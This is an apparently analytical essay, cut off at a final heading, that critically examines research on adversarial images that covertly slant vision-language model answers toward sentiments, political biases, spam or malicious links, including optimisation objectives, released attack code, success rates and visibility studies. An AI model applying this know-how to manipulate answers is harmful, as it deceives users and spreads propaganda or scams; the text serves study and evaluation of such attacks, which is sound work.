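PGD still might not find the best possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, they attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, where the attacker only needs to cause one wrong label. It is unclear whether searches for slanted text are as consistent.

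### Why the answers must depend on the question

If the attacker trained an image on only one question, it might slant the answer to that question and no other. When the attacker uses 40 questions, later training steps tend to undo changes that help with one answer but hurt the rest, so the changes that last are mostly those that slant many answers at once.

Training on varied questions isn't enough to make an image that slants answers. Bailey and colleagues trained their fixed-output image on instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers, but used the same target sentence for every instruction. With a single target, the easiest way to lower the training loss is to make the model ignore the question.

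A fixed corpus causes a similar problem. For their jailbreak image, Qi and colleagues minimised

Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x′)

where x′ is the altered image and the yᵢ are their 66 derogatory sentences. The formula contains no user question at all. The search makes derogatory text more likely in general, and nothing connects that text to the contents of the picture. A corpus of 66 cheerful sentences would probably fail in the same way as a slanting attack, by making the model enthusiastic about nothing in particular.

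Qi and colleagues also used PGD with batches of eight, for 5,000 steps, so their search method was almost the same as the one for slanting images. The difference in behaviour must come mostly from the training text. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of image at the same perturbation budget and concluded that the attacker has to train on answers about the picture to keep the model's answers on topic, because a small change to the pixels is not enough.

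The training data for a slanting image pairs each question with its own answer. A description of a chart's axes, for example, doesn't answer a question about whether to sell. A model whose answers didn't depend on the question would do badly on nearly all the training pairs, so the search tends to select pixels that leave the model able to use both the question and the picture. Spam images are a partial exception because their training answers all end with the same sentence, though a proper answer comes first.

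The training pairs consist of single questions, while real users often ask follow-ups. In the apple demonstration, the slant lasted through at least a short conversation. When the user asked "Why?", LLaVA explained the apple's colour in the same partisan terms.

Prompt matching, by contrast, copies the probabilities that the target model assigns to each word when given a written instruction. These probabilities give the search more information per example than ChatGPT's finished answers do, but they limit the image to effects the instruction could achieve.

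### Cost and released code

Zhang and colleagues report the time needed to train and evaluate one image for each of their three VLMs:

| Model | Hours per image | GPUs (48 GB each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA | 1.5 | 2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3.5 | 1 |

The GPUs were NVIDIA A40s or A6000s. These are professional cards, but one person could afford to use them to make a few such images. Slanting every picture on a busy news site would take far more computation, because each combination of picture and slant needs its own search. Once an image is made, the attacker can post it repeatedly without further computation.

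In *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the code and data they released with the paper and estimate that reproducing the main results takes 200 hours of computing. But fifteen pictures, twelve meta-objectives and three models make 540 altered images, which would take about 1,080 hours at the speeds given above. The lower estimate may assume faster hardware or fewer pictures.

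The release contains:

- clean pictures and the question-answer data from ChatGPT
- scripts that make altered images for each model and meta-objective
- scripts that put the test questions to the VLMs, with or without an altered image
- notebooks that score the answers, compare clean and altered pictures, and test defences

Users have to download the VLMs separately. The package's question-answer data are important because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o would not write exactly the same answers if asked again. Some of the scoring, including the results for GPT-4o, has to be done by hand.

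The archive is on Figshare, a public repository for research materials. USENIX Security, the conference that published the paper, requires permanent public access to the artifacts of all accepted papers, according to its *Badges* page.

A user makes a slanting image with one command, which specifies a picture, a file of questions and answers, and an instruction such as "negative". The program saves the altered picture as a bitmap, a format that normally preserves exact pixel values. A second command collects the VLM's answers about the altered picture. Zhang and colleagues intend the code only for research and evaluation, but users can substitute their own pictures and slanted answers, so an attacker would not have to write the optimisation code from scratch.

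## How strongly do the images slant sentiment and political stance?

Zhang and colleagues tested their images on three open models from 2023: MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use the language model Vicuna 13B, and LLaVA, which uses Llama-2 13B. They used 15 pictures and 60 test questions per picture, so each success rate is based on about 900 answers. They compared these rates with the rates for clean pictures, both with and without an explicit instruction.

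The table gives the share of answers that had the intended sentiment or political slant.

| Intended slant | Model | Clean picture | Explicit instruction | Altered image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| | LLaVA | 13% | 68% | 41% |
| | InstructBLIP | 11% | 36% | 43% |
| Negative | MiniGPT-4 | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| | LLaVA | 3% | 25% | 5% |
| | InstructBLIP | 26% | 2% | 18% |
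| Neutral | MiniGPT-4 | 66% | 78% | 70% |
| | LLaVA | 84% | 82% | 85% |
| | InstructBLIP | 63% | 69% | 83% |
| Republican | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| | LLaVA | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| | InstructBLIP | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| Democratic | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| | LLaVA | 0% | 37% | 15% |
| | InstructBLIP | 0% | 10% | 37% |

The political results are the easiest to interpret because none of the three models gave politically slanted answers with unaltered images, so any slant must come from the altered pixels. On average, the altered images produced the intended political slant in 30% of answers. That is a large effect for a change to a picture of an everyday object, but even the most successful combination, Republican bias on MiniGPT-4, worked less than half the time.

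The images shifted answers most consistently toward positive sentiment. The share of positive answers rose by 26 to 32 percentage points on every model, which is about a third of the answers that were not already positive.

The images meant to make answers negative mostly failed. Compared with the clean picture, they doubled the rate of negative answers on MiniGPT-4, barely changed it on LLaVA and lowered it on InstructBLIP. Averaged over the three models, the rate was 19% with the negative images and 15% with the clean picture. It is unclear why the effect was so small. Llama-2 models can be negative, since Das and colleagues trained strongly negative backdoors into them. The pixels may have mostly copied the measured style of ChatGPT's training answers and not their slant.

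The neutral images had little room to improve on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, whose answers were mostly neutral anyway. On InstructBLIP they added 20 points.

The other seven meta-objectives cover language, formality, spam and links. Altered images made MiniGPT-4 answer in Spanish or French about 80% of the time, but LLaVA and InstructBLIP did so only 21% to 37% of the time. The rates of English and formal answers were near 100% with or without an attack, so those two results provide almost no information about the images' effect. The altered images produced informal answers 18% to 36% of the time, compared with 1% to 7% for clean images. They also produced promotions for Bitconnect 33% to 51% of the time and the malicious link 22% to 31% of the time, both up from zero.

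These rates measure how often a slant appears, not how strong it is. If the clean answer is already negative and the altered image makes it much more alarming, as happened with the stock chart, the rate doesn't change. The rates also cover only the slant (condition α), since Zhang and colleagues measured separately whether the answers fit the questions.

### Do the images match an explicit instruction?

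Zhang and colleagues conclude that all twelve meta-instructions achieve results comparable to those of explicit instructions. They list this first among the paper's five major claims in their code's documentation.

A simple count seems to support calling the images "comparable" to written instructions. Across 36 comparisons, covering twelve meta-objectives on three models, the image did better in 25, tied in two and did worse in nine. But many of the individual results were far apart, in both directions. On InstructBLIP, the image produced spam in 49% of answers and the instruction in 1%. On LLaVA, the instruction did better on the slants that matter most to a propagandist, which are positive and negative sentiment and both political biases. Its lead was more than two to one for Democratic bias.

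In some cases, the image also outperformed the instruction only because both backfired and the instruction did so more. For negative sentiment on InstructBLIP, the image scored 18% and the instruction 2%, both below the clean rate of 26%.

InstructBLIP gave mostly informal answers whether the prompt asked for a formal or an informal "spin". Without either instruction, 94% of its answers about clean pictures were formal. That fell to 13% when it was asked for a formal spin, and when it was asked for an informal one, 99% of its answers were informal. The model was probably reacting more to the presence of extra text in the prompt than to the text's meaning.

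This makes the explicit instruction a poor benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reused the prompts they had written for ChatGPT, a far more capable model, and a different wording might have worked better on these three. The results show that one untuned sentence is not an upper bound on the success of prompt injection, although Zhang and colleagues had described explicit instructions that way in their 2024 version. The gain over the clean rate matters more for the attacker, who can't add text to the conversation.

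### How much the numbers changed between versions

The 2024 version reported the same kind of experiment on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, with five pictures and 20 test questions for each. Some of its results are very different. Each table cell gives the clean rate, then the rate for the altered image.

| Intended slant | MiniGPT-4, 2024 | MiniGPT-4, 2025 | LLaVA, 2024 | LLaVA, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
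| Positive | 23% → 62% | 18% → 44% | 39% → 66% | 13% → 41% |
| Negative | 11% → 34% | 16% → 33% | 3% → 47% | 3% → 5% |
| Republican | 0% → 17% | 0% → 45% | 0% → 32% | 0% → 18% |
| Democratic | 0% → 48% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 22% | 0% → 15% |
| Spam | 0% → 56% | 0% → 51% | 0% → 91% | 0% → 33% |

Between the 2024 and 2025 versions, LLaVA's negative rate fell from 47% to 5% and its spam rate from 91% to 33%, while MiniGPT-4's Republican rate rose from 17% to 45%. Readers would conclude from the 2024 version that negative spin works very well on LLaVA, and from the 2025 version that it doesn't work at all.

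Chance variation between questions can't explain this. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n answers would be about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

which gives 10 points for a rate of 47% on 100 answers, and 3 points for a rate of 45% on 900. But the answers are not independent, because all 60 answers about a picture depend on the same perturbation. In the extreme case where every answer about a picture goes the same way, the 2025 experiment has only 15 independent results, and the margin for the 45% rate is about 25 points. The true margin is somewhere in between. The spread of the rates across pictures would narrow it down, but the published table gives only averages. Anyone with the released code could work this out.

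The choice of pictures probably matters a lot. The 2024 pictures all came from ImageNet, while ten of the 15 in 2025 came from MS COCO. The baselines, which don't involve altered images, also changed between the two years. LLaVA's rate of positive answers fell from 39% to 13%, and MiniGPT-4's success rate when explicitly told to be informal rose from 8% to 60%.

New pictures may not be the whole explanation, though. If the five ImageNet pictures were the same in both experiments and LLaVA again gave negative answers for them 47% of the time, the overall rate would have been at least 16%, even with no negative answers for the ten new pictures. The actual rate was 5%, so either the ImageNet pictures changed as well, or something else did, such as ChatGPT's training answers.

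I would therefore put little weight on any single rate. 

In both versions, the images raise positive sentiment by 26 to 39 points and produce political slant in a sizeable minority of answers where there was none before. LLaVA's gain in positive sentiment was nearly identical (27 points, then 28), even though the two rates used to calculate it each fell by about 25 points between versions.

### What the classifiers count

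The sentiment classifier labels each answer negative, neutral or positive. It was trained on tweets from 2018 to 2021, according to its Hugging Face description, *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022). In the description's example, the classifier labels "Covid cases are increasing fast!" as negative, although the sentence reports bad news without taking a side.

The classifier therefore partly measures the subject of an answer. It could classify a sober account of storm damage as negative, and a slanted answer that plays the damage down as neutral. Comparing with the clean rate partly corrects for this, because the picture and questions stay the same.

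ChatGPT judged the political slant. The clean rate of zero is reassuring because it means ChatGPT almost never flagged the intended bias in ordinary answers. But ordinary answers about everyday objects are easy to judge, and the method description mentions no comparison with human judges.

Other studies suggest that ChatGPT recognises political slant about as well as a person does, and that neither does it very well. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), three people labelled a small set of political documents as left, centre or right. They agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with them 62.7% of the time. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports a similar result for ratings of 200 model answers, with an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of language models. The match was weaker in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy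 in LLMs* (2026), where the average scores of three models and three people had a correlation of 0.626. However, that test was deliberately run on the type of answer on which the models agreed least.

Many of these disagreements come from the texts themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and found that language models agree more with human labellers when those labellers agree with each other. But agreement doesn't prove a label is right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models tend to agree with each other more than people do and have their own biases, which is a problem for contested labels such as political affiliation.

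LLaVA's answer that a red apple stands for the redistribution of wealth is clearly slanted, and ChatGPT probably detects most answers like it. ChatGPT is likely to be much less reliable on subtle slants, which would be more useful to an attacker. If it misses them, the published rates are too low.

ChatGPT might also be better at recognising one side's bias than the other's. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking a model's error rate for each label separately on a sample with trusted labels. Without that check, MiniGPT-4's rates of 45% for Republican bias and 38% for Democratic bias don't show which bias is easier to produce, especially since the order was reversed in the 2024 rates, at 17% and 48%.

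### Covert political bias

A judge who sees one answer at a time can also miss bias that shows only when answers are compared. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure "covert political bias", a tendency to treat similar subjects from the left and the right differently. They study the models' own tendencies in text conversations, with no attacker and no images.

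They made 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They gave each model the same request about both members of a pair, such as to describe how good or how bad each one is. Using four adjectives and five wordings gave 1,000 paired requests per model. Asked to criticise two religions, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more qualified critique instead. A reader who saw only one of these answers might not notice anything wrong.

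Phan and colleagues use two scores, and higher is better for both:

- **Sentiment Consistency** measures whether the two answers use similar rhetoric. A language model compares them using a list of 38 techniques, such as leaving out context, burying a fact in the middle of a paragraph, or hedging only one side's claims. It then rates the pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- **Helpfulness Consistency** measures whether each answer deals with the request directly. Without it, a model could do well by hedging everything. The old Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 48.6% on sentiment, above all the newer commercial models, but only 24.4% on helpfulness.

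Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the main results and repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Range over four judges | Helpfulness Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 36.8–44.4% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 33.1–44.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 26.8–41.7% | 76.3% |
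| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 28.7–37.5% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 26.1–34.6% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 24.1–32.0% | 71.5% |

A model that Phan and colleagues trained to be consistent ranks first under every judge. The rest of the ranking changes with the judge, although they write that it stays the same. GPT-5.5 ranks third of these six on sentiment when it is the judge, and last when Gemini is. The wording of the request matters even more. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% when asked to argue that something is good or bad, and 18.0% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it is.

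These scores are therefore rough, but they show that a zero rate of political bias on unaltered images depends on which images are used and what judges the answers. If Zhang and colleagues had used photographs of politicians and compared the answers in pairs, they would probably have found some asymmetry before altering any images. They might also have found slants that ChatGPT labelled "no bias".

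Sentiment Consistency alone couldn't measure the effect of a meta-instruction, because it shows the size of an asymmetry but not its direction. A scale that Phan and colleagues use in training would work better. For each topic, Gemini writes one answer with a covert left-wing spin and one with a covert right-wing spin, and a judge rates where the model's answer falls between them, from 1 to 5. The same scale could be used to compare answers about clean and altered images, and would detect shifts too small to change a label.

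The work also suggests where an attacker could get subtler training answers. Phan and colleagues asked four models for pairs of covertly slanted answers. A judge found a strong contrast without open advocacy in 99.4% of pairs from Claude Opus 4.7 and 94.4% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 11.7% from GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether an image could reproduce a slant that might depend on only a few words.

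### Do the images unlock suppressed abilities?

Developers turn a language model into a VLM partly by instruction-tuning it on questions and answers about images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this training suppressed some of the language model's ability to follow other instructions, and that their altered images "unlock" it. This would explain why LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when asked to in writing, but 21% of the time when given an altered image.

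Some of the results fit this idea. MiniGPT-4 followed written requests for Spanish 79% of the time, so the image had little ability left to unlock, and it did about as well (80%). The images' advantage was largest where the models mostly ignored the written request.

A simpler explanation, however, is that each image was optimised for 2,000 steps on 40 examples of the desired answers, while the explicit instruction is a single sentence that nobody adjusted for these models. An optimised prompt would probably work better than an unoptimised one even if instruction tuning had suppressed nothing. The spam results in particular don't require a hidden ability, because the image only has to make one fixed sentence likely.

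Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Give the original language model a written description of the picture and the same explicit instruction. If it also fails to comply, instruction tuning didn't cause the failure.
- Optimise the written instruction on the same 40 examples, by testing many wordings or including some of the examples in the prompt. If the best version matches the image, the image has no special access to suppressed abilities.
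- Test copies of a VLM saved at different points during instruction tuning. The conjecture predicts that written instructions will work less and less well as the training goes on, while newly optimised images will keep working.
- Repeat the comparison on a VLM whose developers left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only the parts that process the image. The language model itself can't have lost any abilities in that case, so a large advantage for the image would count against the conjecture in its simplest form.

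## Do the answers stay relevant and the changes stay hidden?

A slanted answer is of little use to an attacker if it makes the user suspicious. The answer has to fit the question, which is condition β, and the picture has to look normal. Zhang and colleagues checked both with four automated tests:

- ChatGPT judged, yes or no, whether each answer was relevant to the picture's labelled subject and answered the question.
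- The VLM itself was the judge of the label: asked whether, for example, "apple" describes the altered picture, it had to reply yes or no.
- The VLM's image encoder converted the original and altered pictures to vectors, and Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compared the brightness, contrast and structure of the two pictures. Identical pictures score 1.

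For comparison, they ran the same tests on jailbreak images made with Qi and colleagues' method and the same perturbation budget. They also measured how similar each picture was to unrelated pictures and to augmentations, which are copies with ordinary edits such as compression, blurring and flipping. The figures for altered images are averages over all the meta-objectives.

| Test | Picture | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
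| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer relevant | Clean | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| | Altered | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| | Jailbreak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label accepted | Clean | 69% | 100% | 93% |
| | Altered | 67% | 96% | 83% |
| | Jailbreak | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Embedding similarity | Augmentation | 0.685 | 0.414 | 0.427 |
| | Altered | 0.580 | 0.335 | 0.269 |
| | Jailbreak | 0.393 | 0.311 | 0.162 |
| | Unrelated | 0.535 | 0.230 | 0.181 |
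| SSIM | Augmentation | 0.378 | 0.392 | 0.387 |
| | Altered | 0.351 | 0.365 | 0.351 |
| | Jailbreak | 0.173 | 0.188 | 0.181 |
| | Unrelated | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

### What ChatGPT counted as relevant

About 96% of answers about the altered pictures were judged relevant, two to four percentage points fewer than for clean pictures. This is the best evidence that the attack leaves the model able to answer questions.

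The comparison with jailbreak images is less reliable than the 0% suggests. The jailbreak figures for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA exactly match those in the 2024 version, although the set of pictures changed, so they probably come from the older experiment. Jailbreak images also sometimes leave the model's answers normal, and ChatGPT should have judged at least those answers relevant. Still, the gap is so large that the true rate for jailbreak images is surely far below 96%.

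ChatGPT's test was lenient, however, because it detects only off-topic answers, and an on-topic answer can still look very suspicious. MiniGPT-4's answers were rated relevant 98% of the time under the language meta-instructions, even though the Spanish and French images made it switch language about 80% of the time. Someone who asked a question in English would immediately notice a reply in Spanish. Answers under the spam and link meta-instructions also passed 95% to 97% of the time.

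The label test is weaker. MiniGPT-4 rejected the correct label for 31% of clean pictures, so its 67% acceptance rate for altered ones means little. InstructBLIP's acceptance rate fell by 10 points on average, and by 20 for the spam and link images, which suggests that some perturbations interfere with recognising the main subject. A "yes" shows only that the model can still match the picture to one word. It could be wrong about the number of people or the direction of a line on a chart.

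### Relevant answers can be unfounded

Relevance is a much lower standard than accuracy or fairness. For the unaltered photograph of armed men, LLaVA described a row of men with rifles, probably soldiers, and added that the picture alone does not show what they are fighting for. When the "terrorists" meta-instruction was hidden in the pixels, it answered that the men were "likely members of the Taliban, preparing for an attack". This answers the question of who is in the picture, so it should pass a relevance test, but LLaVA had no basis for naming the group or saying that the men were preparing for an attack.

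Something similar happened with the diagram from Zhang and colleagues' paper. When asked whether the paper is good, LLaVA replied under a negative meta-instruction that "the paper is described as a bad paper", though no such description existed. Its answer for the clean diagram was also unfounded, because it called the paper well written after seeing a single figure. A fair test of accuracy would therefore have to count errors for clean images too.

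An experimenter could easily estimate how much information the perturbations destroy by asking factual questions with known answers, such as how many men are in a photograph or what a chart's highest value is, and comparing the error rates for clean and altered pictures. Zhang and colleagues leave this question to future work.

### How many answers are both slanted and relevant?

Zhang and colleagues report the slant and relevance rates separately, but the attacker needs answers that are both. If a is the share of slanted answers and b the share of relevant ones, the share that are both must satisfy

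a + b − 1 ≤ share that are both ≤ the smaller of a and b

On MiniGPT-4, 44% of answers were positive with the positive image, and 96% were relevant across the three sentiment meta-instructions. Assume that 96% also holds for the positive image alone. Out of 100 answers, 44 are then positive and four are irrelevant. If all four irrelevant answers are positive, 40 answers meet both conditions. If none of them are, 44 do. The true figure is thus between 40% and 44%, and the separate reporting makes little difference. (The clean rate accounts for up to 18 points of it.)

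Uncertainty about whether the slanted answers were also relevant matters more when slant is rare. With LLaVA, the two political images produced the intended slant in 16.5% of answers on average, and 96% of all answers were relevant. Between 12.5% and 16.5% of answers were therefore both slanted and relevant, so up to about a quarter of the slanted answers might have been irrelevant to the question.

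The bounds are this narrow only because nearly all the answers were relevant. When no single rate is close to 100%, separate rates can be very misleading. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) shows this for a different attack, which altered pictures so that Qwen3-VL would mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answers named the new object as the main one, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was. At a budget of 4/255, the model confirmed the new object in 80.6% of 469 cases, but all three conditions held in only 38.2%. The model often blended the two pictures into one coherent scene. Even in a successful case, it described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photograph of the dog.

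### How similar are the pictures?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the embedding and SSIM scores that their method preserves the content of the images, but the scores only weakly support this.

On MiniGPT-4, the altered images have an embedding similarity of 0.580 to the originals, which is closer to the score for unrelated pictures (0.535) than to the score for augmentations (0.685). The gap between altered images and augmentations may be larger, because Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 0.860 for augmentations of clean pictures on the same model when they tested embedding comparisons as a way to detect altered images. InstructBLIP's altered images are also closer to unrelated pictures, while LLaVA's are slightly closer to augmentations.

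A low similarity score doesn't prove that the content is gone, though. The attack works by changing the encoder's output, so the score has to fall even if the model can still recognise everything in the picture. The jailbreak images also show that the measure is poor. On MiniGPT-4 they score lower than unrelated pictures, although they look like the originals to a person. On LLaVA they score 0.311, almost the same as the slanting images' 0.335, yet none of the answers about them were relevant.

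SSIM measures the pixels and not the model's view of them. For two matching small regions with average brightness m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance s, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / [ (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂) ]

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all the regions. The covariance is high only if the same pixels are light and dark in both pictures, so the two have to line up.

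This makes the augmentations a very lenient baseline. Three of the six types (horizontal flips, shifts or rotations, and changes of perspective) move the pixels out of alignment with the original. A flipped photograph of an apple still obviously shows the same apple, but its SSIM can be close to zero in detailed areas. The L2 and L∞ norms have the same problem. A slight rotation or shift is almost invisible to people but can produce a large distance, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022). An altered image that scores about the same as these edits, at 0.35, could have much more visible damage.

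SSIM scores drop most in smooth areas. For example, suppose a perturbation raises half the values in a patch of uniform sky by 32 levels and lowers the other half by 32. The original patch has zero variance, so its covariance with the perturbed patch is also zero. The perturbed patch has a variance of 32² = 1,024. With the usual c₂ of about 58.5, the patch scores 58.5 / (1,024 + 58.5), or about 0.05. With changes of 8 levels, it would score 0.48.

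*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses better comparisons. It compares its adversarial images with a two-pixel crop-and-resize and a nearly lossless JPEG copy. The perturbation was comparable to the crop and larger than the JPEG change, and the paper describes it as small but not strictly imperceptible. The paper also uses LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of an image classifier. In the experiments of *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), participants saw two pictures for one second each and judged whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the share of "different" judgements had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS. By contrast, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that neither SSIM nor the pixel norms match what people judge to be just noticeably different.

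### What a smaller budget costs the attacker

Zhang and colleagues varied the budget for the three sentiment meta-instructions on MiniGPT-4. The second column below gives the largest root-mean-square change each budget allows, a kind of average over all the values in the picture. For an L2 budget of ε and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is ε/√150,528, assuming values run from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Largest average change (levels out of 255) | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
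| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean picture | 0 | 8% (probably 18%) | 16% | 66% |
| L2, ε = 6 | 4 | 25% | 20% | 76% |
| L2, ε = 12 | 8 | 40% | 20% | 78% |
| L2, ε = 24 | 16 | 83% | 35% | 72% |
| L∞, ε = 16/255 | 16 | 26% | 27% | 54% |
| L∞, ε = 32/255 | 32 | 44% | 33% | 70% |

The 8% clean rate for positive answers is probably a misprint. The three clean rates should add up to 100%, and they do only with the 18% given in the main results.

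With that correction, halving the L∞ budget from 32/255 to 16/255 cuts the gain in positive answers from 26 points to 8. At 16/255, the neutral image does worse than no attack. At the smallest L2 budget, the gain in positive answers is only 7 points. Zhang and colleagues write that the results at L2 budgets of 6 and 12 are similar and offer a good balance between stealth and success. That was reasonable for the 2024 positive-sentiment figures of 41% and 49%, but not for the corrected figures of 25% and 40%.

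The 83% rate at an L2 budget of 24 stands out because it is nearly twice the rate at the default budget and well above the 61% for an explicit instruction. The average change can be no larger than at 16/255, but an L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the changes on the pixels that matter most. If the result holds up, the default experiments understate how strongly an image can slant answers toward positive sentiment. But concentrated changes could also produce conspicuous spots, so they may be more visible than the same average change spread across the image.

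### What people can see

Zhang and colleagues ran no user study. They show one picture at each budget and cite *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) as evidence that an L2 perturbation of 6 is less noticeable than an L∞ perturbation of 16/255. This supports the claim that the changes are hard to notice at the smallest L2 budget, where the attack barely works, but not at the default L∞ budget of 32/255 or the L2 budget of 24.

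Studies of other attacks give a rough idea of what people notice:

- *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested 330 people on bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They identified most altered pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.
- Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, mixed 25 altered pictures with 25 clean ones. Participants spotted 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.
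- In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered versions side by side, at budgets that included 16 and 32 levels. Visibility rose strongly with the budget.

The first two studies' results differ widely at 8/255, probably because they used different attacks and pictures. Zhao and colleagues also showed 10 people 40 pictures altered by four methods, all at 16/255, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures made with one method and 30% of those made with another. This shows that two perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility, but the percentages are not detection rates, because the participants had to pick exactly half.

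The default budget for slanting images is four times the one at which people identified over 80% of the bird photographs, so someone who looked closely would probably see the noise in many of these images, especially on a plain background such as a chart's. But the participants in these studies knew that some pictures were altered and were looking for the changes. A user who finds a picture online has no such warning and usually no original to compare it with, and might mistake the noise for poor compression. How often users would notice the noise, or connect it with a strange answer, is unknown.

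Attackers might also manage with smaller changes than Zhang and colleagues used. In experiments by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar on a much newer model, the rate of complete replacement of one object by another rose from 8.7% at 2/255 to 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. However, they matched the picture's visual tokens to those of a target picture, and a slant has no obvious target picture. They also did not require their perturbations to survive compression or resizing, which pictures posted online often undergo. The budget needed also depends on the goal. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar note that Bailey and colleagues could force a fixed sentence from LLaVA 94% of the time at 4/255, but could not make it consistently assert a false fact at that budget. A slant may well be closer in difficulty to the false fact, because it has to carry over to many different questions.

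## What other image changes shift a model's opinions?

Zhang and colleagues train their images only on answers with the slant they want. In *Phi*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) also use answers with the opposite slant, which they train the image to make less likely. They call this attack preference hijacking. In one of their scenarios, a tourist finds an altered landscape photograph online, asks a VLM whether the place is worth visiting and gets an unfairly harsh answer.

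In one example, the model described an unaltered photograph of a city at dusk as busy, lively and energetic. When shown the altered version, it used an obscenity, mentioned piles of trash and called the atmosphere "quite chaotic and miserable". In another example, a user showed the model a picture of gold bars and asked if owning them appealed to it. The model replied that it has no personal preferences, but with the altered picture it said that buying precious metals did appeal to it.

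### Training on pairs of opposite answers

Each training example contains a picture, a question, a wanted answer and an opposite answer. One question is what the city photograph tells us about city life. The wanted answer is that city life is hectic and overwhelming, and the opposite answer is that it is vibrant and fast-paced. Lan and colleagues had a model without safety training write the answers to questions about pictures, so that it wouldn't refuse.

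They adapted their objective from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. In the symbols used for meta-instructions, it is:

minimise over δ: −E[ log σ( log( P(y⁺ | x + δ, p) / P(y⁺ | x, p) ) − β · log( P(y⁻ | x + δ, p) / P(y⁻ | x, p) ) ) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E is the average over the training examples, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first ratio measures how much more likely the wanted answer is with the altered picture than with the clean one, and the second measures the same for the opposite answer. The loss falls when the first ratio rises or the second falls. β sets how much the opposite answer counts.

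DPO normally changes a model's weights and compares the result with a frozen copy. Here the weights stay fixed, so the same model's response to the clean picture can serve as the reference. Lan and colleagues search for δ with PGD, as Zhang and colleagues do.

The table shows a worked example for one pair, with invented probabilities and β = 1. Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller, because each is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

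| What the perturbation does | Wanted answer | Opposite answer | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Shifts the opinion | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.02 → 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Copies only the style of the answers | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the wanted answer becomes four times as likely and the opposite answer a quarter as likely. The logarithms of the two ratios are 1.39 and −1.39, which differ by 2.77. Since σ(2.77) is 0.94, the loss is −log 0.94, or 0.06.

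The third row shows the preference loss's advantage over cross-entropy. Cross-entropy would fall by 1.39, which rewards the image for copying a style that both answers share. The preference loss doesn't change, because the two ratios cancel out.

But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will give the wanted answer. In the second row, the opposite answer is still slightly more likely, because the objective rewards a change relative to the clean picture, regardless of which answer ends up ranked first.

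Lan and colleagues also describe β inconsistently. In their main equation, it multiplies only the second ratio's logarithm, but in their appendix's algorithm, it multiplies both. If β is 0.1 and applies only to the second, the loss in the third row falls to 0.25, which again rewards copying style. If β applies to both, the two ratios still cancel out.

### Results on three models

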